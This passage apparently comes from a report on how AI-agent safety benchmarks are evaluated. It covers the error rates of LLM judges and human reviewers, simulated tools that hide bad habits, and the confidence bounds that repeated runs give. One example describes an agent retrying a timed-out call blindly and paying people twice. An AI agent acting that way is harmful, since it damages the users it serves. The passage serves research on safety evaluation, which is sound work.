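Language-model judges make mistakes that can change the result. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the harms reported by the judge in Jones and colleagues' study. In one set of severe cases involving Claude Opus 4.5, the judge reported harm for 93.3% of the variants, and reviewers confirmed it for 56.7%. Jha and colleagues had a second model assess 150 of their unsafe runs, and the two models agreed 82% of the time on whether a run contained unsafe behaviour. Shayegani and colleagues report 93.75% agreement between their judge and people, but on only 48 runs, all by the same model.

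Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people compared recordings of agents repairing harm. One reviewer preferred an agent only because it finished in 13 seconds instead of 19. In another comment, a reviewer criticized an agent for never checking that its fix had worked.

Programs are more consistent, but someone still has to decide what they should count. Three people who judged 106 changes from SABench reached no clear majority on 28 of them. In the migration test, a program could compare the databases and detect informative calls, so only the agent's report would need a judge.

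Simulated tools can make bad habits look harmless. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), an inserted timeout always means the call never ran, so an agent can retry blindly without risking a duplicate action. A developer who chose an agent by its score on this test might pick one that pays people twice in real use. A simulation also contains only the side effects its designer thought of. If the test migration has no billing system, no agent can break one, and an agent that would have checked it gets no credit.

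A test also needs many runs, because occasional harm is easy to miss. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) repeats its tasks and gives a range for each damage rate. If an agent does no damage in eight runs, its true damage rate could still be as high as 36.9%, and after sixteen such runs it could be as high as 20.6%. By the same calculation, the upper limit after a hundred runs without damage is 3.6%, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes nearly 3,700. The main results for SABench and VERIHARM-BENCH come from a single run per model and task, which is enough to compare averages across many tasks but is very little evidence of whether an agent is safe on any one of them.
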